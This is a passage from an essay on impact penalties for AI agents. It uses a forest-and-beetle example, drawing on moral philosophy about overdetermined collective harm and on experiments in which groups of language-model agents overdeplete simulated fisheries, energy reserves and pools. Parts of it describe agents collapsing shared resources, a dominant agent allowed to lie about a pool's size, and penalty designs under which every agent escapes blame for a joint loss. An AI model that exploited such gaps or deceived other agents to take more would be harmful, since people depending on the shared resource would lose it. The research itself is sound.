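
p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), added up over every possible past that ends in s₀

It then chooses the θ that makes s₀ most likely. The calculation assumes that the person usually acts in line with those preferences. It also requires a model of how the world changes by itself, so that the robot can distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway.

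In small simulated worlds, this method worked where penalties on change did not. A robot with no instructions saw apples in a basket beside some trees and continued the harvest, while robots penalized for change left the apples alone. But some of the inferred preferences were wrong. The algorithm gave apples on trees a negative value, as if the person disliked them there. In another world, the person had used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running, and the algorithm inferred both that the person wanted a running train and that the person did not want batteries. The two preferences would have left nearly the same evidence. Neither mistake made the robot fail its task, but a robot acting on the supposed dislike of batteries might well throw some away.

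An agent can make the same error with a half-cleared forest. Suppose it finds 30 patches standing and initially thinks people are equally likely to want to keep the forest or to prefer open land. It assumes that one person shaped the landscape, and that this person had a 2 per cent chance of leaving only 30 patches if they valued forest and a 30 per cent chance otherwise. The agent then calculates the probability that people prefer open land as 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent, which gives it good reason to go on clearing.

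The agent's inference may be right, since people clear land because they want fields. But if seventy owners each cleared one patch without thinking about the total, as in Kahn's small decisions, a count of 30 patches could be just as likely among people who valued the forest. If the probability of that count is 30 per cent under both hypotheses, the agent should stay at even odds. The agent goes wrong when it treats the sum of many separate choices as one person's choice.

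The evidence can also favour protection. A grove still standing in the middle of farmland resembles the untrodden carpet, because somebody has probably spared it on purpose. Rows of newly planted saplings would suggest that people want more forest, which the agent could not learn from any penalty on change. But Shah and colleagues found that their robot would break a vase that lay far from anywhere the person had needed to go, because the person's route gave no evidence about it. A remote patch that nobody has yet had a reason to clear would be equally unprotected.

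### What records can correct

A person with a shifted baseline has forgotten what was there before or never learned it. A per-step penalty leaves out the past because a designer wrote it that way, often for good reasons. The designer can put the past back by storing a map of the original forest and passing it on to every deployment, and the map would affect every calculation from the day someone installed it. Changing people's minds is harder. Soga and Gaston note that giving people information about the environment often has only limited and short-lived effects.

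A penalty formula may resemble an organization more than a forgetful person. Gilchrist distinguishes personal from institutional shifting baselines in *Reversing personal and institutional shifting baseline syndromes*, which concerns Britain's national parks. If an office's rule is to compare each year's forest only with the previous year's, its reports will show a series of small declines until someone changes the rule, even if everyone who works there remembers the old forest perfectly.

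Someone also has to find the records. Alleway and colleagues describe how researchers reconstructed snapper catches in eastern Australia for up to 60 years before the period covered by the official stock assessment, which led managers to start their model earlier. Researchers studying Baltic Sea cod went back to before the Second World War. Incomplete records can mislead, though. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly complains that the UN's food agency fills in missing catches for the present but not for the past, so a steep fall looks like stability. A forest map could have the same defect if satellites detect small woods that earlier surveyors left out.

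The designer who chooses the map may also have a shifted baseline and regard the oldest convenient satellite image as the natural state. The human and mathematical versions of the problem would then reinforce each other.

### The case for letting the baseline move

A fixed baseline can penalize an agent for changes it did not cause, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt. When Shah and colleagues penalized a robot for any departure from the starting state, the robot immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

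A penalty that the agent cannot influence does no such harm. If a storm fells ten patches and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.10 a year until they regrow, regardless of what it does, the penalty gives it no reason to act differently. The penalty becomes a problem when the agent can reduce it. For instance, if villagers have since turned those ten patches into orchards, the agent has an incentive to tear the orchards out and replant the forest. A fixed limit has a different drawback. An agent that had to keep 98 patches standing could not clear even a narrow firebreak after the storm.

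Any fixed baseline also needs a date. Suppose a forest had 40 patches in 1950, 100 in 2000 after farmers had abandoned the land, and 70 today. It is 30 per cent smaller than in 2000 but 75 per cent larger than in 1950, so an agent penalised for every deviation from the 1950 map would have a reason to clear 30 patches. In the Oceana interview, Monbiot gives the real example of the North Sea, where a 1970 baseline allows people to announce that fish stocks are almost back to their natural condition.

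Choosing an earlier baseline is not neutral either. Alleway and colleagues point out that a baseline sets the point from which changes matter, and that what came before can be ignored. They add that colonizers used the idea of pristine nature to justify taking land from Indigenous people, many of whom had looked after it for thousands of years. An agent that restored a forest to its state "before people" might remove the practices that had maintained it.

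The beetle needs more than 30 patches, regardless of how many existed in 1950 or 2000. A designer who knows that number can build it into the penalty without choosing a historical baseline. When nobody knows what a species needs, an old map is a rough substitute. It may also be the only way to find out that a species nobody now expects to see once lived there.

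## Why each agent's share of a joint loss can come out as zero

Even a designer who knows that the beetle needs more than 30 patches can end up penalizing no agent for its loss. Suppose 60 patches stand, and ten agents, each with a different owner, clear four patches each at the same time. That leaves 20, so the beetle dies out. As before, each patch is worth 0.01 and the beetle 0.5.

A per-step penalty compares the actual forest with the forest that would have stood if one of the ten agents had done nothing. The other nine would still have cleared 36 patches and left 24, too few for the beetle. The agent is therefore penalized 0.04 for the trees it cleared and nothing for the loss of the beetle, and the same is true of every other agent. At least three agents would have had to abstain to save the beetle, because two abstaining would have left 28 patches, which is too few, and three would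 have left 32, which is enough.

An agent's marginal contribution is the difference it makes to an outcome, given what all the others do. Each agent's marginal contribution to the extinction is zero because the loss is overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even if any one agent had cleared nothing. A single agent that cleared all 40 patches would have received the full penalty of 0.5, because one agent's penalties add up to the whole loss when no other agent changes the forest.

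The total also changes strangely with the number of agents that take part.

| Agents that clear | Patches left | Beetle | Charge for the beetle, per clearing agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32 | survives | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 28 | dies out | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 24 | dies out | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | dies out | 0 | 0 |

With eight agents, any one of them could have saved the beetle by abstaining, so each is penalized for the beetle's full value and the penalties add up to eight times the loss. If a ninth agent joins, no agent could have saved the beetle alone, so the penalties add up to zero.

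The penalty also depends on timing. If the ten agents act one after another, and each penalty is calculated only from the present state, the eighth agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for reducing the forest from 32 patches to 28. An inaction rollout that correctly predicts the ninth and tenth clearings removes this penalty, because those two clearings would have wiped out the beetle even if the eighth agent had done nothing. Better forecasts make the penalty miss this extinction, even though they help it detect delayed extinctions in other cases.

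### Judging each act by its own difference

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejects an obvious remedy, which is to give everyone an equal share of the result. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped in a flooding shaft, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives alone. If each of the five counts as saving a fifth of the miners, joining the platform counts as saving 20 lives and going elsewhere as saving only 10. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins them, ten people die unnecessarily.

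It seems better to ask what would have happened without the act, which is also what a per-step penalty does. Parfit then shows where this leads with two men, X and Y, who shoot the same victim at the same time. Either shot alone would have killed him. The argument has four steps:

1. An act harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it.
2. The victim would have died without X's shot, because of Y's, and without Y's shot, because of X's. So neither man harms him.
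3. If an act can be wrong because of its effects only when that single act has bad effects, neither man acts wrongly.
4. That is absurd, so the assumption in step 3 must be false.

Parfit keeps the definition of harm and concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To decide whose acts belong to the set, he picks the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. X and Y form such a group, which excludes a bystander who might also have acted differently.

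In the forest, any three of the ten agents form a smallest group, so there are 120 such groups, and each agent belongs to 36. Parfit met the same difficulty with five people on a platform that needs only four, and answered that we must then look at what each person had reason to believe. The rule still explains why none of the ten agents is innocent, but it doesn't determine how much of the loss to assign to each.

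Not every joint harm is overdetermined. In another of Parfit's examples, fishermen on a lake each take more fish than they should. Each reduces the total catch by much more than he gains, but the loss is spread so thinly among the others that none of them notices his part in it. A penalty that counted everybody's losses would reflect the harm each fisherman does, as a penalty on trees does in the forest. The beetle's loss is different because the last few clearings add nothing to it.

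### A small chance of a large loss

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to solve the problem by judging individual acts rather than groups. He argues that consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, can condemn an act that probably makes no difference if it has a small chance of causing very large harm.

One example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have been sold. Most purchases change nothing. But a customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. In general, suppose that n people act, that one of their acts triggers a harm of size B, and that their acts do good worth g in total. The expected value of each act is then

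(1/n) · (g/n − B) + ((n − 1)/n) · (g/n) = (g − B)/n

This is negative whenever the harm exceeds the good.

Kagan adds a correction that also applies to the ten agents. Whether a customer makes a difference depends on the total for the day, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed at home. Even the fiftieth customer, whose purchase prompted the second order, made no difference. If exactly 50 people had come, each of them would have made a difference. The same reversal occurs in the forest between eight agents and nine.

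To apply this reply to the forest, suppose the agents think the beetle's extinction threshold is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 99 patches. Each agent's clearing reduces the final forest from 24 patches to 20, which makes the difference between survival and extinction if the threshold is 20, 21, 22 or 23. The chance of that is 4 per cent, so each agent's expected charge is 4 per cent of the beetle's value, or 0.02, and the ten charges add up to 40 per cent of its value. Together, the agents reduce the forest from 60 patches to 20, which destroys the beetle if the threshold is anywhere from 20 to 59. The chance of that is 40 per cent, so the total of the charges exactly equals the group's expected damage.

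The charges add up to the group's expected damage because the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, which makes every patch equally important. If the agents had seen live beetles with 60 patches standing, they could rule out thresholds of 60 or more. Each charge would then rise to about 6.7 per cent and the group's expected damage to about 67 per cent, so the charges would still add up to the expected damage.

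The repair works only if the penalty counts small expected charges. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If every component has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a country with many reactors will soon have one. A penalty that rounded small expected charges down to zero would fail in the same way.

### When the agents know too much

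Kagan concedes that the argument fails for someone with better information. A customer who knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens would expect to do no harm by buying the sixty-seventh, so the purchase would not be wrong on consequentialist grounds. Kagan treats such knowledge as rare, but in the forest it could be fairly common, as the following figures show.

| What the agents believe about the threshold | Each agent's expected charge | Ten charges together | Group's expected damage |
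|---|---|---|---|
| anywhere from 0 to 99 | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| anywhere from 21 to 40 | 15% | 150% | 100% |
| anywhere from 25 to 35 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| exactly 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the beetle's value. The charge falls to zero once the agents know that the threshold is at least 24, even if they don't know it exactly, because no single agent can then bring the forest back above it. Ecological research that narrowed the threshold's possible range from 21–40 to 25–35 would therefore remove the charge.

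Budolfson (2018) makes this a general objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. In the paper's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows these facts knows that one purchase has almost no chance of pushing sales past 18,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero extra shirts printed, not one.

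Budolfson argues that it is a mistake to infer "my act has a 1 in n chance of triggering the effect" from "one of n acts triggers the effect". The real chance depends mostly on how far the situation is from the tipping point. Supply chains contain buffers, such as meat that expires on the shelf, and even small buffers matter because they are reliable. For a similar reason, switching off the lights at home probably doesn't change how much power the generators produce.

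The T-shirt case differs from the beetle case in that Richard's sales fall short of the tipping point, while the ten agents have gone past theirs. If 90 patches had stood at the start, the ten agents would have left 50, and the beetle would have survived. Each agent's penalty for the beetle would again have been zero, and correctly so. We therefore can't tell from the zero penalties alone whether the beetle survived.

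Uncertainty about the other agents can also restore a charge. Suppose that everyone knows the threshold is 30 and thinks that each of the others will clear with probability p. An agent makes the difference only if exactly seven of the other nine clear, which has the probability

36 · p⁷ · (1 − p)²

When p is 0.9, this is about 17 per cent, so the expected charge is substantial. When p is 0.99, it is about 0.3 per cent. Agents that learn one another's habits will therefore expect a smaller and smaller charge for the beetle, even though their behaviour has not improved. Agents built on the same model may be especially good at predicting one another.

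In a 2011 reply to Kagan, "Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm", Nefsky objected to an earlier step, Kagan's claim that every case of this kind must contain a trigger. Kagan argues for this claim using a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. If no two neighbouring settings ever felt different, a victim who reported no pain at setting 0 would have to report none at setting 1, at setting 2, and so on up to 1,000, where the pain is terrible. So at least one switch must make a difference to how the victim feels. Nefsky is concerned that there may be no precise fact about which acts have harmful outcomes.

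Consequentialists have answered in two ways. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that either many of the contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large changes, and that the expected harm is much the same either way. Nye, writing about environmental destruction, extends the expected-consequences argument to cases without precise facts and concludes that it fully accounts for our reasons to reduce our ecological footprints.

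Vagueness matters to designers mostly when they choose what to measure. A species is usually either present or gone, but there is no precise point at which a forest becomes "degraded". If human overseers grade a forest as healthy or degraded, most clearings will leave the grade unchanged. Kagan's argument implies only that the grade changes at some point, not that any agent is penalized for the change when ten act at once.

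### Could zero be the right answer?

If nine bulldozers are certain to flatten the habitat whatever the tenth agent does, the tenth seems to achieve nothing by abstaining. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this verdict and blames the other actors rather than the moral theory. The theory is at fault only if people who all successfully follow it together cause the disaster. Ten agents trained with the same penalty meet that condition, because each does exactly what the penalty encourages.

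In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) also withdraws his claim that we sometimes need to appeal to groups, and turns to what each person has reason to believe. If each shooter thought he was acting alone, each is to blame for attempting murder. If they agreed on the plan beforehand, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other more likely to shoot. Something similar could be true of the forest. A company that sends out all ten agents makes the whole difference to the beetle when it decides to send them, even if none of the agents does so later.

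The draft compares such situations to a landscape where higher ground represents better outcomes. In a "flat valley", nobody can climb by moving alone, though several people could climb together. Parfit mentions overdetermined destruction of the environment as a real case. Abstaining from the destruction cannot make things worse and may help if enough others also abstain, so anyone who sees the slightest chance of that should abstain. But if abstaining has a downside, the valley becomes a lower peak, where any one person's move makes the outcome worse.

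The ten agents are on such a peak if each cleared patch earns a reward of 0.05. An agent that clears four patches gains 0.20 and loses 0.04 for the trees, a net gain of 0.16. If all ten agents clear their patches, the group gains 1.60 and loses 0.50 for the loss of the beetle, leaving 1.10. If only seven do, the group gains 1.12 and keeps the beetle.

Under the penalty, the agents can settle with either seven or all ten of them clearing. When seven clear, an eighth would gain 0.16 by clearing but be penalized 0.50 for the loss of the beetle, so it abstains. When all ten clear, an agent that abstained would lose 0.16 without saving the beetle. Parfit expected people to solve many such problems by aiming for the most obvious outcome. In the forest, however, the best outcome requires three agents to give up their reward, and there is no obvious choice of which three.

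### Low impact while the others are off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) deliberately use this gap in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, an early proposal for AI systems. They penalize an AI for its impact, measured against a world in which nobody ever managed to switch it on.

A strict penalty of this kind would stop an AI from doing anything large, including things people want. In the paper's example, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI, Alice, works out the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, works out the vertical one. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, and Bob only about worlds in which Alice is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI counts its own answer as low-impact. But both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid and deflects it away from Earth.

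The arrangement works only if the two cannot observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein say that robots that could see each other moving about would have to explain away what they saw, and their behaviour would become undefined. They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, and describe this as a patch for one issue.

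Indifference might prevent AIs from deliberately working through one another, but it would not obviously save the beetle. An agent that treated the other nine as absent would compare 60 patches with 56 and find the beetle alive in both cases. If it counted them as present, it would compare 24 with 20 and find the beetle gone in both, so it would receive no penalty under either assumption.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider defining an AI's impact as low if it is undetectable. If no surviving record can tell us whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person presumably had very little impact. One version of the definition measures how much information about the world, perhaps fifty years later, an observer would need before the odds that the AI had been turned on shifted tenfold.

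Fifty years after the ten agents finish, the forest has regrown but has no beetles. An observer can't tell from the beetles' absence whether any particular agent was ever switched on, because the other nine would have been enough to wipe them out. Old tree rings might still show which patches somebody had cleared, which would be some evidence of the agent. The observer could easily tell that the agents as a group had been there.

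### Three ways to divide the bill

A designer can calculate the penalty for the whole group and then divide it among the agents, instead of letting each agent calculate its own difference. The joint penalty for the beetle is 0.5. The following calculations leave out the trees.

A difference reward takes the group's result and subtracts what it would have been without agent i:

Dᵢ = R(all agents) − R(all agents except i)

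The method uses the same marginal contribution as before, which is the joint penalty R with an agent's action minus R without it. For each of the ten agents, this is 0.5 − 0.5, or zero, so the method also gives each agent a zero share of the joint loss.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it as

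φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every group C that does not include agent i, n is the number of agents, and v is the joint penalty for a group. In the forest, adding an agent changes the penalty only when seven have already joined. There are 36 such groups, each with a weight of 1/360, so the agent's share is a tenth of 0.5, or 0.05. The fraction is a tenth because each agent is eighth in a tenth of all possible joining orders. The ten shares add up to the whole loss.

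The third method is the blame formula of Rustagi and Saisubramanian. It asks how much lower the joint penalty could have been if agent i alone had behaved differently:

bᵢ = ½ · (R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / (the sum of all the b's)

R is the actual joint penalty, Rᵢ is the lowest joint penalty agent i could have achieved alone, R* is the highest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the forest, R, Rᵢ and R* are all 0.5, so every agent has the same b and receives a penalty of 0.05.

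The last two methods agree here, but they would give different shares to an idle eleventh agent. Its Shapley value is zero because it adds nothing to any group. Under the blame formula, it could not have reduced the penalty, but neither could any of the others, so all eleven have the same b and each is assigned about 0.045. The formula is meant to assign less to agents that are already doing their best, but when a loss is overdetermined, it gives them the same share as agents that are not.

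Agents may keep clearing even when the whole loss is divided among them. A Shapley charge of 0.05 is less than the 0.16 each agent gains by clearing. If the beetle were worth 2.0 instead of 0.5, the charge would be 0.20, and agents would gain by dropping out until seven were left. Under a difference reward, the charge with all ten clearing would still be zero, however valuable the beetle was.

Equal shares also bring back the objection about the miners. An agent that abstains alone escapes its Shapley charge and gives up its reward, but the beetle dies anyway. Kagan rejects shares because they don't show whether an act makes a difference. That is a good objection to using shares to advise one person who cannot influence the rest. It matters less to a designer who sets one rule for all ten agents, because the rule can change what all of them do. Nefsky's later work offers some support for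 looking beyond the difference a single act makes. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* considers how a person's choice can matter as a means to an outcome when one choice more or less seems to change nothing.

### Robots that do harm together

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested their formula on teams of robots. Each robot first plans its own task and ignores side effects. A central monitor estimates the harm the combined plans would cause and divides the penalty among the robots, and the robots then plan again. The task has priority, so a robot avoids harm only as far as its task allows.

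In one simulation, underwater robots collect chemical samples from the seabed and carry residue around. One robot near a coral does little or no damage, but several carrying samples nearby at the same time can harm it. The other two simulations use a kitchen, where ingredients must stay away from the rubbish bins, and the warehouse with the narrow corridor. In all three, the blame formula reduced the joint penalty more than the alternatives did, although only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took about four minutes for the coral simulation and almost three and a half hours for the kitchen.

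In the forest, too, the beetle would survive if five of the ten agents found another route, because 40 patches would remain. But this requires other routes that are just as good. If clearing four patches is the task itself, an agent that puts its task first will clear them.

The researchers also ran two real robots through an indoor version of the coral task, on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The rate of harmful states was 40 per cent without any correction, 39 per cent with difference rewards, and 10 per cent with a version of the blame method that also learned from imagined alternatives. It was 47 per cent with a third approach, in which each robot weighed its own reward against the harm to others.

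It isn't clear that overdetermined harm explains the large gap between 39 and 10 per cent. Either robot could incur the penalty alone, so a robot's own choices often made a difference. The comparison may also be unfair to difference rewards. The printed formula for that method subtracts the highest penalty the robot could have caused, while the blame formula subtracts the lowest. This could be a misprint, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, the method would not have measured the robot's contribution to the harm.

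The shape of the penalty matters more for the beetle. Rustagi and Saisubramanian make the joint penalty grow with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, reasoning that an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes things worse. The first robot adds the most and each later one adds less. A threshold has the opposite shape, since the first seven agents in the forest do the beetle no harm and the eighth destroys it. Under the logarithm, removing any one robot lowers the penalty, so no robot's contribution is exactly zero. With ten robots and a penalty of log(N + 1), these contributions add up to about 40 per cent of the total. The experiments therefore never tested the case in which every contribution is zero.

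The monitor also has to know what counts as harm and how much, either from its designer or from people's feedback. For the beetle, it would need to know the extinction threshold and the plans of all ten agents before they acted. It would also need some authority over the agents, which belong to ten different owners. It could then refuse the eighth clearing, but that would limit the total loss rather than share out blame.

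Later work has reduced the computation needed to calculate each agent's contribution. An exact Shapley value for ten agents can require the results of 1,024 groups, and the number doubles with each extra agent. For teams of language models, each result may require rerunning the whole conversation, with different replies. Jiang and colleagues instead trace which agent introduced, repeated or combined each idea in a single conversation, then divide the credit according to what the final answer depended on. In a three-agent medical question-answering task, their method made 85.7 per cent fewer calls to the model than an exhaustive Shapley calculation and ranked the agents in largely the same order.

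Their method assigns credit for an answer and has not been applied to side effects. It also needs the conversation to show what the answer depended on. A record of the ten agents would show 40 cleared patches and a missing beetle, but not that eight agents would have been enough to cause the loss.

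## How groups of AI agents have treated shared renewable resources

Researchers have let groups of language models share simulated supplies of fish, grass and electricity that replenish, and measured how much the agents take. Nobody appears to have tested ten AI agents on a forest that is a beetle's habitat.

### The lake and its arithmetic

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built the simulation from which much of this work starts. It is called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its fishery version, five agents running on the same language model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month has three stages:

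1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the program carries out all five decisions at once.
2. The agents see what the others caught and discuss it in ordinary language.
3. The fish left in the lake double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x in total, it will hold 2(h − x) tons next month, up to a maximum of 100. The stock doesn't shrink if x is at most h/2. The agents can therefore catch 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each. Over 12 months, each agent can catch 120 tons this way, compared with 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month.

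Small excesses add up quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty it in the third. But if they take only 6 tons each in the second month, the lake is full again by the end of it.

### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the fishery and on two settings with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a river that factories pollute. Each model ran five times in each setting, with instructions that encouraged neither greed nor cooperation. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the others never kept it going that long, and several smaller models used up the resource in the first month every time.

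The researchers attribute this mainly to a failure to foresee the long-term effects of greedy choices on the group. When they asked models in isolation how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the shared resource going for longer. This suggests that foresight matters, but stronger models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation doesn't establish that foresight is the cause.

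A more direct test added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone caught more than a specified amount. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where "What if everybody did that?" is a way of judging an action. With the added sentence, runs lasted four months longer on average. However, the sentence also told the agents the sustainable catch, so they may have needed help with the arithmetic as much as with the moral reasoning.

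Discussion also reduced overuse, which was 22 per cent higher in the four most successful models when agents could not talk. Agents were less successful at restraining a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. When one joined four established GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

### When there is not enough for everyone

Later experiments used newer models and made the resource scarcer. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated four households that share an energy reserve with a capacity of 60 kilowatt-hours. Each household has surplus electricity by day and a shortage at night, and together they need 11 kilowatt-hours a night from the reserve. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and cannot refill by itself once empty. Heavy use also wears down its capacity. The agents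 could not communicate, and each had instructions to maintain its own electricity service.

The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, on average over 24 rounds, as a percentage of the half-full level.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
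| 11.00 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10.00 kWh | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

At the slowest refill rate, the agents nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. If the households had used about a sixth less electricity, their use would have roughly matched the refill, and they were able to switch off some of their demand. Instead, they protected their service early on, and between 93 and 99 per cent of the electricity they had to take from the public grid came in the second half of the run.

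Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a coordination failure, and their calculations suggest that selfishness alone does not explain it. Simulated households that cared only about themselves kept the reserve healthy if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents behaved like households that gave later rounds less weight. The experiment can't show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall to about 10 per cent at the slowest rate but did not help the other two models.

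In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five fishing agents make their own laws. They wrote each law as a short program, tested it and voted on it, and any law that passed applied in every later round. Laws could cap catches, fine agents for excess catches, redistribute savings or expel a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round, and an agent that ran out of fish and savings had to leave for good.

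Rehm ran eight models five times each. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed five agents, the share was 5 per cent with or without laws. When it could no longer feed all five, laws raised the share only from 0 to 2.5 per cent.

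Rehm attributes much of the failure in the harshest setting to the voting. Agents often proposed expelling someone so that the rest could survive, but they rarely passed such a law if the preview named who would be expelled. A shared treasury of 100 units raised survival in that setting to 27.5 per cent, mostly without expulsions. Binding rules seem to work better when they don't require anyone to lose everything.

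### Unequal power and large groups

Agents can also ruin a resource because they gain by doing so. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw money from a pool that doubles each round. When the agents were equal, five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run, without any discussion.

One of the five models was GPT-4o, so newer models can't fully explain the improvement over GovSim. The payoffs also gave agents less incentive to take more. Every agent received an equal share of what was left in the pool, so taking another $3 raised an agent's payoff for that round by only a quarter of a point.

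Borah then let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool survived fell by 34.5 per cent when the last agent was a "boss" with the same limit as the others. It fell by 72.7 per cent when that agent was a "king" that could take everything left, and by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable extraction correctly, but with a king its pool collapsed in the first round or two. Borah concludes that the dominant agent's behaviour, not poor reasoning, caused most collapses.

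In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups by having models write strategies as code in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies, half when told to serve the group and half when told to serve themselves. In the resource game, an agent could harvest with restraint or take twice as much. If everyone took the larger amount from a full stock, the resource disappeared permanently after one round.

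The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever setup earned more. In groups of four, the population ended up with 91 per cent of the achievable welfare, on a scale from the worst possible total to the best. In groups of 64, it ended up with 15 per cent, and selfish strategies made up about four-fifths of the population. Willis and colleagues identify a conflict of interest in which a selfish agent usually earns more than the restrained agents in its own group, but a small group that contains only restrained agents does so well that others copy it. Large groups almost never contain only restrained agents.

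Even in groups of 64 where every strategy came from Gemini and aimed to serve the group, welfare reached only about 50 per cent.

### Agents that think alike

When all the agents in a group think alike, predicting what the others will do may help only a little. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, without letting the agents talk to each other. The resource lasted on average about 3 of the 12 rounds with ordinary reasoning, and about 4 when each agent predicted the others' actions and responded to them. The gain was small because an agent that expected the others to harvest had a reason to harvest first.

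The resource lasted about 10 rounds when the researchers instead had each agent work out whether the pool was shared, how the group should divide it and which part was its own. Because the agents were nearly identical, they tended to choose the same division, and each used its label, such as A0 or A3, to work out which share to take.

The same similarity can leave a resource unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents chose between two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In 24 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, the nine agents with unfinished jobs learned that the recovered server was working, and all nine chose it. It could process only six jobs, and the other server, which had room for two, went unused. With two other models, giving each agent a different number spread the requests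 out, even though nobody told the agents what the numbers were for.

If the ten agents in the forest were identical, they would have similar trouble settling which three should abstain to save the beetle.

### One agent for everyone

A single agent acting for all ten owners could decide for all of them. It would also receive every penalty, so the per-step penalties would add up to the whole loss. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with a separate agent for each user, in 77 scenarios with up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The resources were a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a shared order or booking, and a queue for software changes, none of which grows back.

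Separate agents did worse overall than coordinators in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams whose members could exchange messages achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, while the coordinators achieved 64 and 32 per cent. Without messages, the teams achieved 7 and 2 per cent. In the software queue setting, the teams delivered about 80 per cent of the achievable value and the coordinators delivered more than 90 per cent.

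These were mostly failures to coordinate, and the agents often did too little. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. When agents shared orders and bookings, messages usually reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for it to read them before ordering. In the clinic, most models did at least as well without direct messages, probably because the agents could still read shared patient notes.

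The remedies differed accordingly. With a leader told to put the most valuable work first, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator on the computing budget. When orders were blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers simply reran them. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems which arise on their own may have no leader. The coordinator's advantage also came partly from seeing every request at once, so we can't infer from it how much a single set of penalties would help.

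### Would a side-effect penalty have worked?

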